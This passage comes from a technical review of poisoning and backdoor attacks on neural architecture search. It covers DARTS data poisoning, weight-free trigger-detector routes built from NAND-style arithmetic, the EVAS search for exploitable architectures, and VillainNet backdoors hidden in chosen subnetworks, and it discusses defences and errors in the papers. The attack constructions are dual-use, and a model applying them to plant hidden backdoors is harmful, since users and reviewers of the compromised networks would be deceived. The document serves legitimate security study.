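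The attack is also easy to notice because the resulting classifier only guesses. Nobody would deploy it, so the owner mainly loses the search time, which was 18 to 36 hours per run on the researchers' own computers. An attacker who can edit the list of operations can probably edit the rest of the search program too, and could do something harder to notice. The experiments are perhaps more useful as a warning about mistakes, because an engineer who carelessly adds a numerically unstable operation could ruin a search in the same way.

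### The worst architecture DARTS can choose

An attacker who can only alter data has to work with the operations the owner has allowed. Coalson and colleagues wanted to know how bad an architecture could be within that limit, so they ran DARTS in reverse. The normal search adjusts the architecture's scores to lower its loss. The reversed search, which they call Anti-Search, adjusts them to raise it:

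$$\mathcal{L}_{ours}=-\mathcal{L}_{xe},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{xe}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They then retrained the architectures on clean CIFAR-10 images and compared them with architectures drawn at random from the same search space. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, the average results over five architectures of each kind were:

| How the architecture was chosen | Test accuracy |
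|---|---|
| Normal DARTS | 97.20% ± 0.14 |
| At random | 96.88% ± 0.25 |
| Reversed DARTS | 93.46% ± 0.12 |

The worst architecture from the reversed search had no convolutions in its main repeating block, which consisted almost entirely of pooling operations. The corresponding block from the original DARTS study had four convolutions. Pooling summarises features but can't learn new ones, so the poor result makes sense. More surprisingly, the network still classified over 93% of the images correctly.

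These figures suggest an upper limit on the damage. An attacker who fully controlled the search's choices would lower accuracy by about 3.74 points, which is 374 extra errors on the 10,000 test images. An attacker who only made the search no better than chance would lower it by 0.32 points, or 32 errors. The limit is an estimate, because the reversed search may have missed a worse architecture, and it applies only to this search space and dataset. It doesn't apply to Wu and colleagues' attacker, who can add operations that the owner never meant to allow.

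### Poisoning the images and keeping the labels

Coalson and colleagues then tried to push DARTS towards such architectures by changing only its data. They assumed an attacker who knows how the search works and can get altered images into the dataset, for example by posting them on websites where the victim collects images. The attacker's goal could be to lower accuracy, but they also mention wasting time as a possible goal, since a disappointed victim may keep repeating the search.

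Gradient descent lowers the score of an operation when the gradient for that score is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. The attack therefore looks for images that produce positive gradients for convolutions and negative ones for everything else. In slightly simplified notation, it minimises

$$L_{adv}=\sum_{\text{connections}}\left(\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{non-conv.}}\frac{\partial L_{xe}}{\partial\alpha_o}-\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{conv.}}\frac{\partial L_{xe}}{\partial\alpha_o}\right),$$

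where $\alpha_o$ is the score of operation $o$ on a connection.

To craft the poisoned images, they picked training images at random and changed their pixels in 250 small steps. No pixel value could move by more than 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and every image kept its correct label. At each step they applied the random flips and crops common in training, so that the changes would still work after them. They measured the objective on either one trained super network or six copies saved at different stages of its training. The six copies were meant to help the images work on a victim's network, whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

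For comparison, they also added random noise to images and, separately, replaced labels with random wrong ones. In every case, they ran the search for 50 epochs on the poisoned data and retrained the resulting architecture for 600 epochs on clean data. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

| Type of poisoning | 1% (500 images) | 5% (2,500 images) | 10% (5,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
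| Crafted images, one super network | 97.03% ± 0.20 | 97.26% ± 0.16 | 97.12% ± 0.11 |
| Crafted images, six super networks | 97.07% ± 0.06 | 97.07% ± 0.18 | 97.18% ± 0.15 |
| Random noise | 97.15% ± 0.19 | 97.19% ± 0.04 | 97.06% ± 0.09 |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% ± 0.09 | 96.20% ± 0.46 | 96.37% ± 0.47 |

The crafted images did no more harm than random noise. They lowered accuracy by at most 0.17 points from the clean result, and in one case accuracy rose slightly. Adding more poison didn't make the attack more effective. Searches on both kinds of altered image still produced architectures with three to five convolutions and no pooling in the main block.

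One of the two explanations Coalson and colleagues offer is that the crafted images were fitted too closely to the attacker's own super networks. The victim's network starts from different random weights and is trained on different flips and crops, so the same images produce different gradients.

Their other explanation is that poisoned images have to compete with clean ones. Suppose a connection offers a convolution, a pooling operation and a skip connection. A clean image gives their scores gradients of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which favours the convolution. A perfectly crafted image gives 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which favours the other two. If 10% of the images are poisoned, the average gradient for the convolution is

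$$0.9\times(-0.2)+0.1\times0.2=-0.16.$$

The convolution's score still rises, but 20% more slowly. To cancel the clean images' gradients completely, the poisoned images would need gradients nine times as strong if they made up 10% of the data, 19 times at 5%, and 99 times at 1%. Attacks that make a trained model misclassify one particular image are easier in this respect, because the model can learn that mistake and still do well on the clean data.

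### Why wrong labels did more harm

Wrong labels were the only form of poisoning that clearly worked. With 5% of labels wrong, accuracy fell by one percentage point to 96.20%, which was 0.68 points worse than choosing an architecture at random. That gap was about three times its statistical uncertainty, with five runs on each side. With 10% wrong, the gap was smaller and only about twice its uncertainty. The results also varied more from run to run, which suggests that wrong labels made the search unstable.

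The worst architecture from this test had one convolution in the main block and skip connections everywhere else. Coalson and colleagues suggest that wrong labels contradict the patterns in the images, and that DARTS then tends to select skip connections because they are less likely to add further errors. This attack doesn't need to aim gradients at particular operations, so it doesn't depend on matching the victim's weights.

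Someone inspecting a sample of the data can spot this attack, though, because the wrong labels are visible, such as "truck" on a picture of a frog. At 5%, one in every 20 images would have a wrong label. Ordinary datasets also contain labelling mistakes, so a search can suffer this kind of damage without an attacker.

An owner who also trained the final network on the bad labels, instead of on clean data, would probably lose more than a point of accuracy. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2021) tested that later stage by randomly changing labels in the data used to train finished architectures. Architectures found by automated search lost more accuracy than ones designed by people, and the difference grew with the share of wrong labels. The experiment did not attack the search itself, so it does not show whether wrong labels lead to a worse choice of architecture.

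### How the 2025 version changed the conclusions

In the 2024 version, Coalson and colleagues tested only DARTS, on CIFAR-10. They expected that methods built on DARTS would resist poisoning if DARTS did. For the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they tested four search algorithms against four poisoning attacks, one designed specifically for architecture search, and added CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes.

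They still found only small drops in accuracy, even with large amounts of poison, but they no longer treat a small drop as reassuring in itself. People run these searches to gain a few points at most, and poisoning can remove much of that gain. This was already visible in the 2024 figures, where DARTS beat random choice by 0.32 points and wrong labels lowered accuracy by one point, about three times that gain.

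In the wider comparison, searches that train networks on the data were the least robust, because they depend on the data most. Training-free searches, which score candidate architectures without training them, were the most robust. However, the architectures they chose performed only about as well as ones picked at random, so the search provided little benefit for an attacker to remove.

Coalson and colleagues also discuss possible countermeasures in the 2025 version. In the 2024 experiments, even the strongest attack lowered accuracy by only one point, and results under that attack had a standard deviation of almost half a point. If a defence recovered only part of that loss, the benefit would be hard to detect without many more runs. An owner can still test the search without identifying the poison, by retraining a few randomly chosen architectures on trusted data and seeing whether the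 search result beats them.

### Whether the search is safe or just uses little data

In the 2025 version, Coalson and colleagues found that searches could still produce architectures with improved accuracy when run on unrelated data such as MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. If a search run on digits can find a good classifier for photographs of animals and vehicles, altering a few of those photographs is unlikely to matter much.

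This supports the view that the search is robust mainly because it depends little on its data, as does the narrow range of results. In the DARTS search space, even a random architecture comes within 0.32 points of the one DARTS finds, so the people who chose the operations and the way the blocks fit together had already made most of the useful decisions.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 may exaggerate how well architecture search resists poisoning. *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* (2024) argues that researchers already know what works well on such familiar benchmarks and may have tuned search methods to arrive at those solutions. A method tuned this way could reach a good architecture on CIFAR-10 almost regardless of the images it receives. On an unfamiliar dataset, it might depend more on the data, so poisoning could do more damage.

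However, the data does matter to DARTS, since wrong labels made the search do worse than random choice. One explanation that fits all these results is that DARTS learns something general from its data, namely that convolutions help to match images with their labels. It would learn this from correctly labelled digits as well as from photographs. Small changes to the pixels would not affect what it learns, but wrong labels would weaken it. This is an inference, and a search on MNIST with some of the labels changed would test it directly. If the explanation is right, accuracy should fall there too, even though the final network has to classify photographs and the search uses only digits.

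## Experiments in which the architecture itself carries the backdoor

The search-poisoning attacks could only make a network less accurate. An architecture can also contain a part that reacts to a trigger without using any trained weights, so it keeps working after the owner retrains the network from scratch on clean data. Checking the data and the weights would not reveal it.

Researchers have built backdoors into architectures by adding a trigger detector by hand. They have also searched automatically for structures that happen to be exploitable, but it is less clear whether these are backdoors.

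### A trigger detector with no weights

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues added a second route through an image classifier. This route takes the raw image to a pooling step near the end of the network and applies only fixed arithmetic on the way. It has to start from the raw image because an attacker who doesn't know the victim's weights can't predict what a trigger will look like after several trained layers.

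Their first version looked for a small white square. With pixel values running from −1 (black) to 1 (white), it turned each value $x$ into $(e^x-1)^{10}$. A white pixel gives about 224, while a light grey one (0.5) and a black one both give about 0.01. Ordinary photographs also contain white areas, so the improved version looks for white and black pixels in the same 3×3 region:

$$A=\text{avgpool}(e^{\beta x}-\delta)^{\alpha}\cdot\text{avgpool}(e^{-\beta x}-\delta)^{\alpha}.$$

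The first factor responds to white and the second to black. The attacker tunes the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$. A small checkerboard makes both factors large. The network adds $A$ to its internal values, and a large $A$ swamps the information the network needs to classify the image.

On CIFAR-10, the best of 50 training runs had 80.2% accuracy on clean images and 10.0% on images with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing. The same network without the extra route scored 81.4% on clean images and 77.8% with the checkerboard, so the checkerboard itself did little harm. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then reset all the weights of a backdoored network and retrained it to recognise 12 celebrities. The checkerboard still reduced accuracy to chance, and in their examples the network labelled every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith. The same retraining completely removed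 a *BadNets* backdoor.

However, the attacker could not choose in advance which wrong class the network would output. The extra route disrupts all classes alike, and the new weights determine the output.

### Detecting any trigger and choosing the answer

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed that limit and made the method work with any trigger. They built logic gates from ordinary network operations. For inputs $a$ and $b$ that are each 0 or 1,

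$$\text{NAND}(a,b)=\text{sign}\big((1-a)+(1-b)\big)$$

is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Any logical rule can be written with NAND gates alone, so an attacker can build a detector for any chosen pattern.

Suppose the detector outputs $v=1$ when the trigger is present and $v=0$ when it is not. In one of their examples, the network first subtracts the highest class score from every score, then changes the score $s_0$ of the attacker's class:

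$$s_0\leftarrow s_0-(s_{min}-1)\,v,$$

where $s_{min}$ is now the lowest score. Scores of 2, 5 and 1 become −3, 0 and −4. With the trigger, the first score rises to $-3+5=2$ and its class wins. This happens whatever the scores are, because $s_0$ can't start below $s_{min}$ and so always ends at 1 or more, while no other score exceeds 0. Retraining changes the scores but not this inequality. Without the trigger, nothing changes.

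Langford and colleagues tested 12 designs on CIFAR-10, which differed in how they detected the trigger, carried the signal through the network and used it. All 12 succeeded 100% of the time without reducing clean accuracy. Eleven increased running time by between 3.5% and 8.0%, and the other made the network more than 100 times slower. Ten needed only 6 to 22 extra lines of code.

Networks with and without the backdoor also ended up with bit-for-bit identical weights when trained from the same random starting point, so comparing the weight files with those of a clean copy would not reveal the backdoor. These figures come from the preprint of a paper that Langford and colleagues published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

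### Whether people notice

Langford and colleagues also showed architecture code to 11 students, five of them PhD candidates. In the first part, participants who had not heard about the backdoors spent a minute on each of two architectures and chose the one they preferred. They chose the backdoored one in 12 of 36 comparisons. This is weak evidence about the backdoors, because each pair consisted of two different architectures. All seven people who compared the backdoored MobileNetV2 with MNASNet chose MNASNet, perhaps because they liked its code better. Showing the same architecture with and without a backdoor would have been a cleaner test.

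In the second part, participants knew that backdoors might be present and had two minutes to find anything suspicious. The paper reports their success rate as 37% in one place and "10 out of 55" in another. The 55 includes 25 viewings of clean networks. The results for the individual backdoored networks add up to 11 detections in 30 viewings, or 37%. Participants also suspected something in 10 of the 25 clean viewings, so their suspicions were poor evidence of a backdoor. The most common false alarm was standard code that downloads trained weights.

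One backdoor replaced the variable "x" with identical-looking Cyrillic and Coptic letters, so several variables appeared to be one. The code editor displayed a warning about these characters, but only one of six viewers found the backdoor. Langford and colleagues treat the study as anecdotal because it was so small. A professional reviewer would also have much longer than two minutes.

In January 2024, they gave the same six backdoored architectures to two chatbots. Google's Bard identified about half of the backdoors with the simpler prompts, while GPT-3.5 found almost none. Both systems are too old for the result to indicate what current models can do.

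### Inspecting and changing the architecture

The most direct check is to compile the network into a graph of basic operations and look for routes that bypass the trained layers. Langford and colleagues recommend inspecting the graph after the compiler has optimised it. Some drawing tools are unsuitable. Torchviz, for example, shows only components with trainable parameters, so it leaves out most of these backdoors. Harmless graphs can also look suspicious, and Langford and colleagues give part of the object detector YOLOv5 as an example.

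A reviewer can focus on tracing where the raw image, the final class scores and the outputs of frozen layers go. The trigger detector must take an input whose meaning the attacker knows without knowing the weights, and that input is usually one of these three.

Banning particular operations is unlikely to work. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a NAND gate with just four operations. They suggest instead banning long chains of untrained operations, with exceptions for legitimate ones.

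They also tested a *weight sandbox*, which puts one small trainable layer before the network and another after it. The first layer changes the image, so the detector no longer receives the pattern the attacker expects. They report that this disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy. However, the detector remains in the network, and an attacker who learned the sandbox's weights might work out a new trigger.

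None of these studies tested a super network. The code of a super network builds a different graph for each subnetwork, so it could add a detector to only some of them. A reviewer would need to read that code as well as a compiled graph. This could be hard because automated search often produces irregular designs full of unexplained numbers. Langford and colleagues give MobileNetV3 as an example.

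### Searching for an exploitable architecture

In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) used architecture search to find exploitable networks made entirely of ordinary operations. In their attack, called EVAS, the victim downloads an architecture and trains it on clean data. The attacker trains a separate copy, then trains a *trigger generator*, a second network that alters each image differently to make the copy output a chosen class. The attacker then uses the generator to attack the victim's model.

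EVAS is a training-free search, which estimates how easily a generator would learn to fool each architecture. It connects an untrained generator to a network with random weights and measures how the outputs respond to small changes in the generator's parameters. These responses form a matrix called the neural tangent kernel, and the architecture's score is

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda_{max}}{\lambda_{min}},$$

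the ratio of the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues. Roughly speaking, the eigenvalues indicate how fast training corrects different parts of the error. A low ratio means that all parts improve at similar speeds, so the generator should be easy to train.

Each of six connections uses one of five operations, which gives $5^6=15{,}625$ possible architectures. The search starts with 50 random architectures. At each of 4,000 steps, it samples ten, copies the one with the lowest score, changes one operation in the copy, and replaces the oldest architecture with the copy.

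Pang and colleagues compared one architecture from this search with the standard ResNet18 design and two random architectures. In the retraining test, they kept the generator fixed and trained the model from new random weights.

| Dataset | Architecture | Clean accuracy | ASR on the attacker's copy | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Searched | 94.26% | 81.51% | 64.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 96.10% | 59.73% | 31.15% |
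| CIFAR-10 | Random 1 | 91.91% | 53.21% | 39.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random 2 | 92.05% | 47.04% | 45.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | Searched | 71.54% | 60.97% | 49.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 78.10% | 53.53% | 44.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random 1 | 67.09% | 42.41% | 35.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random 2 | 67.15% | 47.17% | 39.24% |

Clean accuracy is measured on the attacker's copy. On ImageNet16, a set of 16×16-pixel images in 120 classes, the attack success rate without retraining was 55.83% for the searched architecture and 42.28% for ResNet18.

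The searched architecture was the easiest to attack in every comparison, but after retraining on CIFAR-100, its attack success rate (ASR) was only 5.1 points higher than ResNet18's. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures. An appendix lists what appears to be the same architecture, with the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but an ASR of 87.05% instead of 81.51%. If it is the same architecture, its two measurements differed by 5.54 points, which is more than its lead over ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The searched architecture was also less accurate than ResNet18 on all three datasets, so a victim who compared the two would have little reason to choose it.

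The later conference version, *The Dark Side of AutoML*, gives scores for 25 closely related architectures. The one found by the search had the lowest score, 3.48, and the highest ASR. The next lowest score was 3.68, but that architecture's ASR was only 46.76%. The score is therefore only a rough guide to ASR, and small changes to the architecture can remove much of the backdoor's effect.

### A backdoor or a general weakness

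In the hand-built attacks, the attacker first chooses the trigger, then builds a detector for it into the architecture. In EVAS, the model is first trained on clean data, and a generator then learns whatever changes fool it. The architecture contains no secret, so anyone with similar data could train their own generator.

Adversarial attacks work in much the same way, making small, calculated changes to an image that cause errors in ordinary networks. The generator fooled ResNet18, which had no backdoor, 59.73% of the time on CIFAR-10. Like the searched architecture, the second random one remained vulnerable after retraining, with its attack success rate (ASR) falling by only two points.

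Testing the triggers made for the searched architecture, unchanged, on ResNet18 would help settle the question. If they worked equally well there, they would be exploiting something both networks share. Bober-Irizar and colleagues ran the equivalent control by testing their checkerboard trigger on the unmodified network, but Pang and colleagues did not report one.

The second is to run an ordinary adversarial attack on all four architectures, with the same limit on how much it can change each image. If the searched architecture is again the easiest to fool, the search probably found a generally fragile network. Pang and colleagues did not report this comparison either. They suggest that certain combinations of convolutions create "shortcuts" for recognising triggers, but leave this as a hypothesis.

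Other evidence supports the weakness explanation. Bober-Irizar and colleagues modified DARTS to search for an architecture that responds to a fixed trigger. The effect was too small to change many predictions, and fine-tuning removed it within a few epochs. They thought the DARTS search space was too simple to contain a proper trigger detector. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* had also found that architectures from automated search tend to be more vulnerable to several kinds of attack, even when nobody intended it.

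In the defence tests, Neural Cleanse did not flag the searched architecture on any of the three datasets, and STRIP did no better than guessing. Both look for signs of a trigger that works on many images, whereas the generator makes a new trigger for each image. One would also expect these results if the model has no planted backdoor. Fine-Pruning lowered ASR to 72.56% on CIFAR-10 and 54.55% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet16 it cut ASR by 23 points, to 32.57%, a larger drop than the paper's description of a limited effect suggests.

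Adding triggered images to the fine-tuning data, about one in 10,000, raised the attack success rate on the searched architecture to nearly 100%. That would be an ordinary poisoning backdoor, and without the same test on ResNet18, we can't tell how much the architecture contributed.

A general weakness, unlike a hidden detector, would not show up when inspecting the graph, which would contain only normal convolutions and connections. An owner would do better to train a trigger generator against both the new architecture and a familiar one, then compare the success rates. The search could also penalise weak candidates. *Mithridates* (2023) proposes making backdoor resistance a goal of architecture search, but it gives only a toy example and measures resistance to poisoned data, not to a trained generator.

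### Work from 2025 and 2026

No known study independently replicates the EVAS experiments. Newer attacks have developed the hand-built approach instead. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) extends it to language models and to servers that process several users' requests together. The altered architecture lets information pass between requests that should be separate, so an attacker can read or control another user's output. The paper calls the 2022 checkerboard design relatively weak.

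*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that one architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after retraining on ImageNet, compared with under 2% for a *BadNets* backdoor. The figure comes from earlier work, but it needs checking because Bober-Irizar and colleagues did not test ImageNet and Langford and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2025) presents a web-based teaching tool in which users can plant architectural backdoors and try to defend against them.

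## Experiments on backdoors limited to chosen subnetworks

Oygenblik and colleagues developed VillainNet at the Georgia Institute of Technology as an attempt to confine a backdoor to a few chosen subnetworks, so that testing a handful of the others would miss it. The attack changes only the shared weights, not the architecture, so inspecting the graph of operations would not reveal the backdoor.

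### Three ways to poison the same network

The first experiment used a once-for-all network based on MobileNetV3. Oygenblik and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs on GTSRB, a German benchmark of traffic-sign images, until it classified about 96% of clean images correctly. They then put a small square on 10% of the training images and gave those images a label of the attacker's choice, much as in *BadNets*. (The square is black, red or green in different parts of the paper, which probably matters little.)

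The whole super network was first fine-tuned on ordinary poisoned data for 10 epochs. Virtually every sampled subnetwork then gave the attacker's label to nearly all images with the trigger square, while clean accuracy stayed close to 96%. An owner could therefore find this backdoor by running an ordinary detector on any one subnetwork.

Next, they fine-tuned only the medium-sized subnetwork, again for 10 epochs. The backdoor still spread, with an attack success rate (ASR) above 50% in every subnetwork that needed more than about 150 million FLOPs. Only those close to the minimum of 123 million were less affected. This is consistent with how the weights are nested, since many of the larger subnetworks contain all the weights that the fine-tuning changed.

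*SOLAR* (2025) studies accuracy and robustness, not backdoors. It identifies the output layer shared by all subnetworks as a bottleneck in ordinary training and proposes a switchable output layer, which gives each subnetwork its own output weights. These separate weights might also make it easier to confine a backdoor to chosen subnetworks, though nobody appears to have tested this.

The third condition was VillainNet, which trains the target subnetwork to give the attacker's label to images with the square. It also trains the other subnetworks to give the correct label to the same images, and enforces this more strictly the further a subnetwork is from the target. When the medium subnetwork was the target, its ASR was over 90%, and most other subnetworks behaved much like those of an unpoisoned network.

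A backdoor can be confined to the *smallest* subnetwork, even though every larger one contains all its weights, because training can use the larger ones' extra weights to cancel the backdoor. Suppose a narrow subnetwork adds up two channels and a wide one adds up the same two plus a third. The trigger square raises the second channel's output by 4. If training makes the third channel's output drop by 4 when the square is present, the narrow subnetwork's output rises by 4 and the wide one's doesn't change. This explanation is an inference from how the networks are built, and the real ones may do something more complicated.

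### Measuring how far apart two subnetworks are

"Further from the target" needs a definition, and Oygenblik and colleagues tried three. Each gives a number between 0 and 1.

**FLOPs distance** compares the cost of running the two subnetworks. If the target needs $F_p$ operations and another subnetwork needs $F_s$, the distance is

$$\delta_{FLOPs}=\frac{|F_p-F_s|}{F_{max}-F_{min}},$$

where the denominator is the gap between the largest and smallest subnetworks, here 322 million.

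**Architectural edit distance** compares the shapes of two subnetworks. It adds their differences in width ratio over all layer positions to twice their differences in the number of layers per unit, then divides by the same total for the largest and smallest subnetworks. Each of the five units has four layer positions, and all four count even when a subnetwork uses fewer. The largest and smallest subnetworks differ by 3 in width ratio at each of the 20 positions and by 2 layers in each of the five units, so the divisor is $20\times3+2\times(5\times2)=80$.

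The paper compares two subnetworks that cost almost the same but have different shapes. The first needs 181.91 million FLOPs and the second 181.67 million, a difference of 0.24 million, so their FLOPs distance is 0.0007. Their shapes are as follows:

| Unit | First: width ratio, layers | Second: width ratio, layers | Width difference × 4 positions | Layer difference × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 4 | 2 |
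| 2 | 3, 2 | 6, 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | | 24 | 10 |

The edit distance is therefore 34 before scaling, or 0.425 after dividing by 80. The paper gives 32, or 0.40, apparently because of a small arithmetic error. With either value, the two measures differ greatly for this pair. An attacker who weighted by FLOPs would treat the second subnetwork as nearly the same as the first and let the backdoor appear in both. An attacker who weighted by edit distance would try to keep it out of the second.

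**Shared-parameter distance** is meant to capture the overlap that causes the spread. With $W_p$ for the target's weights and $W_s$ for the other subnetwork's,

$$\delta_{shared}=\frac{|W_p\cap W_s|}{|W_p|}.$$

As printed, this "distance" measures similarity. It equals 1 when the other subnetwork contains all of the target's weights and falls towards 0 as the overlap shrinks. If the target is the medium subnetwork, which has 3.25 million weights, the smallest subnetwork's distance is about 0.66, because all of its 2.16 million weights also belong to the medium one. The largest subnetwork's distance is 1, because it contains all of the medium one's weights. If the target is the smallest subnetwork, every other subnetwork's distance is 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

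If the program follows the printed formula, it applies the strictest limits to the subnetworks that overlap the target most, which is the reverse of the stated principle. It may instead subtract the overlap from 1, but then every subnetwork would be at distance 0 from the smallest target, and nothing would limit the backdoor's spread. The attack did confine the backdoor with this measure, so the results alone don't show what the program computes. Anyone building on this measure may want to check the released code first.

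### Results from 1,000 subnetworks

To measure spread, Oygenblik and colleagues sampled 1,000 subnetworks from the MobileNet-based network after each attack on GTSRB. Without any poisoning, these subnetworks gave the attacker's label to 3.34% of images with the square on average, and to 3.42% at most. After ordinary poisoning, the average was 99.7% and the highest 99.9%. The other results were:

| Target | Distance used | Target's clean accuracy | Target's ASR | Highest ASR among sampled subnetworks | Average ASR among sampled subnetworks |
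|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | None | 95.1% | 94.3% | 65.4% | 2.71% |
| Smallest | FLOPs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 19.7% | 3.99% |
| Smallest | Edit | 94.6% | 81.5% | 20.9% | 1.99% |
| Smallest | Shared parameters | 94.8% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 2.54% |
| Medium | None | 95.4% | 95.9% | 82.1% | 4.90% |
| Medium | FLOPs | 95.1% | 91.5% | 46.1% | 6.03% |
| Medium | Edit | 95.4% | 89.1% | 37.7% | 4.33% |
| Medium | Shared parameters | 95.6% | 92.2% | 38.6% | 3.08% |
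| Largest | None | 95.3% | 97.4% | 44.9% | 4.24% |
| Largest | FLOPs | 94.6% | 80.6% | 8.53% | 3.60% |
| Largest | Edit | 95.2% | 88.6% | 14.5% | 3.70% |
| Largest | Shared parameters | 95.1% | 99.4% | 11.1% | 1.83% |

The rows marked "None" come from a version that ignores distance but still discourages the backdoor outside the target. Its averages are already close to the unpoisoned 3.34%, so most of the confinement seems to come from training the other subnetworks to behave correctly rather than from the distances that the paper presents as its main innovation.

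The distances reduced the highest ASR outside the target, which fell from 65.4% to about 20% for the smallest target. They usually also made the backdoor less reliable in the target itself. With FLOPs distance, ASR fell by 18 points in the smallest target and by almost 17 in the largest. The one exception was shared-parameter distance on the largest target, where ASR rose by two points.

The averages are a poor measure of how well the backdoor is hidden. When the attack targeted the medium subnetwork and used FLOPs distance, the average was only 6.03%, but at least one other subnetwork assigned the attacker's label to 46.1% of the triggered images. A tester who knew the trigger and picked that subnetwork would easily detect the backdoor.

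Some of this spread is deliberate. A backdoor in exactly one subnetwork out of an enormous number would almost never run. FLOPs distance lets the backdoor appear in other subnetworks of similar cost, so the attacker can aim at a condition, such as a light load on the processor, without predicting the exact subnetwork that the selector will choose. Edit distance suits an attacker who has read the selector's table and wants one particular entry. The wider the band, the more likely the backdoor is to run, and the easier it is to find. (On average a defender would need to sample about 66 subnetworks, by the paper's estimate.)

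Oygenblik and colleagues were surprised that attacks on the largest subnetwork, which contains most of the weights, did not spread more than attacks on the others. This is less surprising if private weights help to confine a backdoor. Of the largest subnetwork's 6.10 million weights, 2.85 million lie outside the medium one, so training can store the backdoor in many weights that most other subnetworks don't use. The largest subnetwork also has neighbours only below it in FLOPs, while the medium one has neighbours both above and below.

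It is unclear how much of the super network a sample of 1,000 covers. The paper's figure of up to $10^{19}$ subnetworks is for the original once-for-all design, but the MobileNet-based network here followed CompOFA. All the listed targets use the same width ratio for every layer in a unit. Under that restriction, with three widths and three depths per unit and fixed kernel sizes, there are only $9^5=59{,}049$ subnetworks, and CompOFA's rule would leave 243. If kernel sizes could vary, the number would be far higher. A test on the full $10^{19}$ might well give different results, since many more subnetworks would be close to any given target.

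### Other targets and a second network

The wider comparison added a second super network, based on ResNet, and a second dataset, CIFAR-10. Oygenblik and colleagues cut the ResNet-based network to a quarter of its width to fit it on their processors. They also attacked three intermediate subnetworks, named Low, High and Higher for their latency. All these attacks used FLOPs distance, which they considered the hardest case for secrecy. The table gives the ASR in the target.

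| Dataset and network | Smallest | Low | Medium | High | Higher | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 99.4% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 75.0% | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 80.7% |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 97.4% | 99.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 94.7% |

The abstract gives a success rate of about 99%. Half of the 24 targets reached that level, and the average was 96.2%. The two clear failures, at 75.0% and 80.7%, were both on traffic signs, the task closest to the self-driving example that motivates the paper.

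The Low, High and Higher subnetworks also lie off the accuracy-latency frontier (some other subnetwork is at least as good on both speed and accuracy), so a selector like Dynamic-OFA's would never choose them. On GTSRB with the MobileNet-based network, the attack worked best on these three targets. The pattern was reversed on CIFAR-10 with the same network, so being off the frontier doesn't in itself make a subnetwork easier to attack.

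The targeted subnetworks had clean accuracy between 94.2% and 95.9% on GTSRB, and between 80.2% and 86.0% on CIFAR-10. The paper describes this as preserving the usefulness of the model, which is too generous in one case. When the medium MobileNet subnetwork was the target on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 87.9% to 88.7% in the five attacks on other subnetworks. The backdoor appears to have lowered its accuracy by more than four points. It was also less accurate than both the smallest subnetwork (86.0%) and the largest (88.0%) in the same poisoned network, so an owner who plotted accuracy against size would see a dip in the middle of the curve and might become suspicious.

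### Where the backdoor escaped

For three of the four combinations of dataset and network, the only evidence on spread is the ASR in the smallest, medium and largest subnetworks, excluding whichever was the target, instead of 1,000 samples. There are 60 such measurements over all 24 attacks. Most are close to random guessing, but two are very high, both from the ResNet-based network on CIFAR-10.

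In the first, the target was the Low subnetwork, but the backdoor also worked on 99.4% of triggered images in the smallest subnetwork, so the attack failed to keep it out of that one. The rest of that row probably contains a printing error. It lists clean accuracies of 15.6% and 6.31% for the medium and largest subnetworks, with attack success rates (ASRs) above 84%. Such a large drop in accuracy would be extraordinary, so the clean accuracy and ASR columns were most likely swapped.

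This leak may not have been an accident. When the Low subnetwork was the target, the smallest subnetwork had the highest ASR outside the target in all four combinations. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 14.3% in the MobileNet-based network and 99.4% in the other network; on GTSRB, the figures were 4.68% and 17.0%. Of the other targets, the Low subnetwork is the closest in size to the smallest, whose weights make up 84% to 89% of Low's. But similar size can't explain why the leak was almost total in one combination and slight in the other three.

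The second escape was to the largest subnetwork, which reached an ASR of 72.3%. The target was the Higher subnetwork according to the table, but the High one according to the text, which calls the result a "noteworthy exception". The table is more plausible because the Higher subnetwork is much closer in size to the largest one. It has 473 million weights, 83% of the largest one's 571 million, while the High subnetwork has only 155 million, or 27%. The text also gives different FLOPs from the table for several of these subnetworks, so at least some of the numbers probably come from an earlier version of the experiment.

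### Differences between runs

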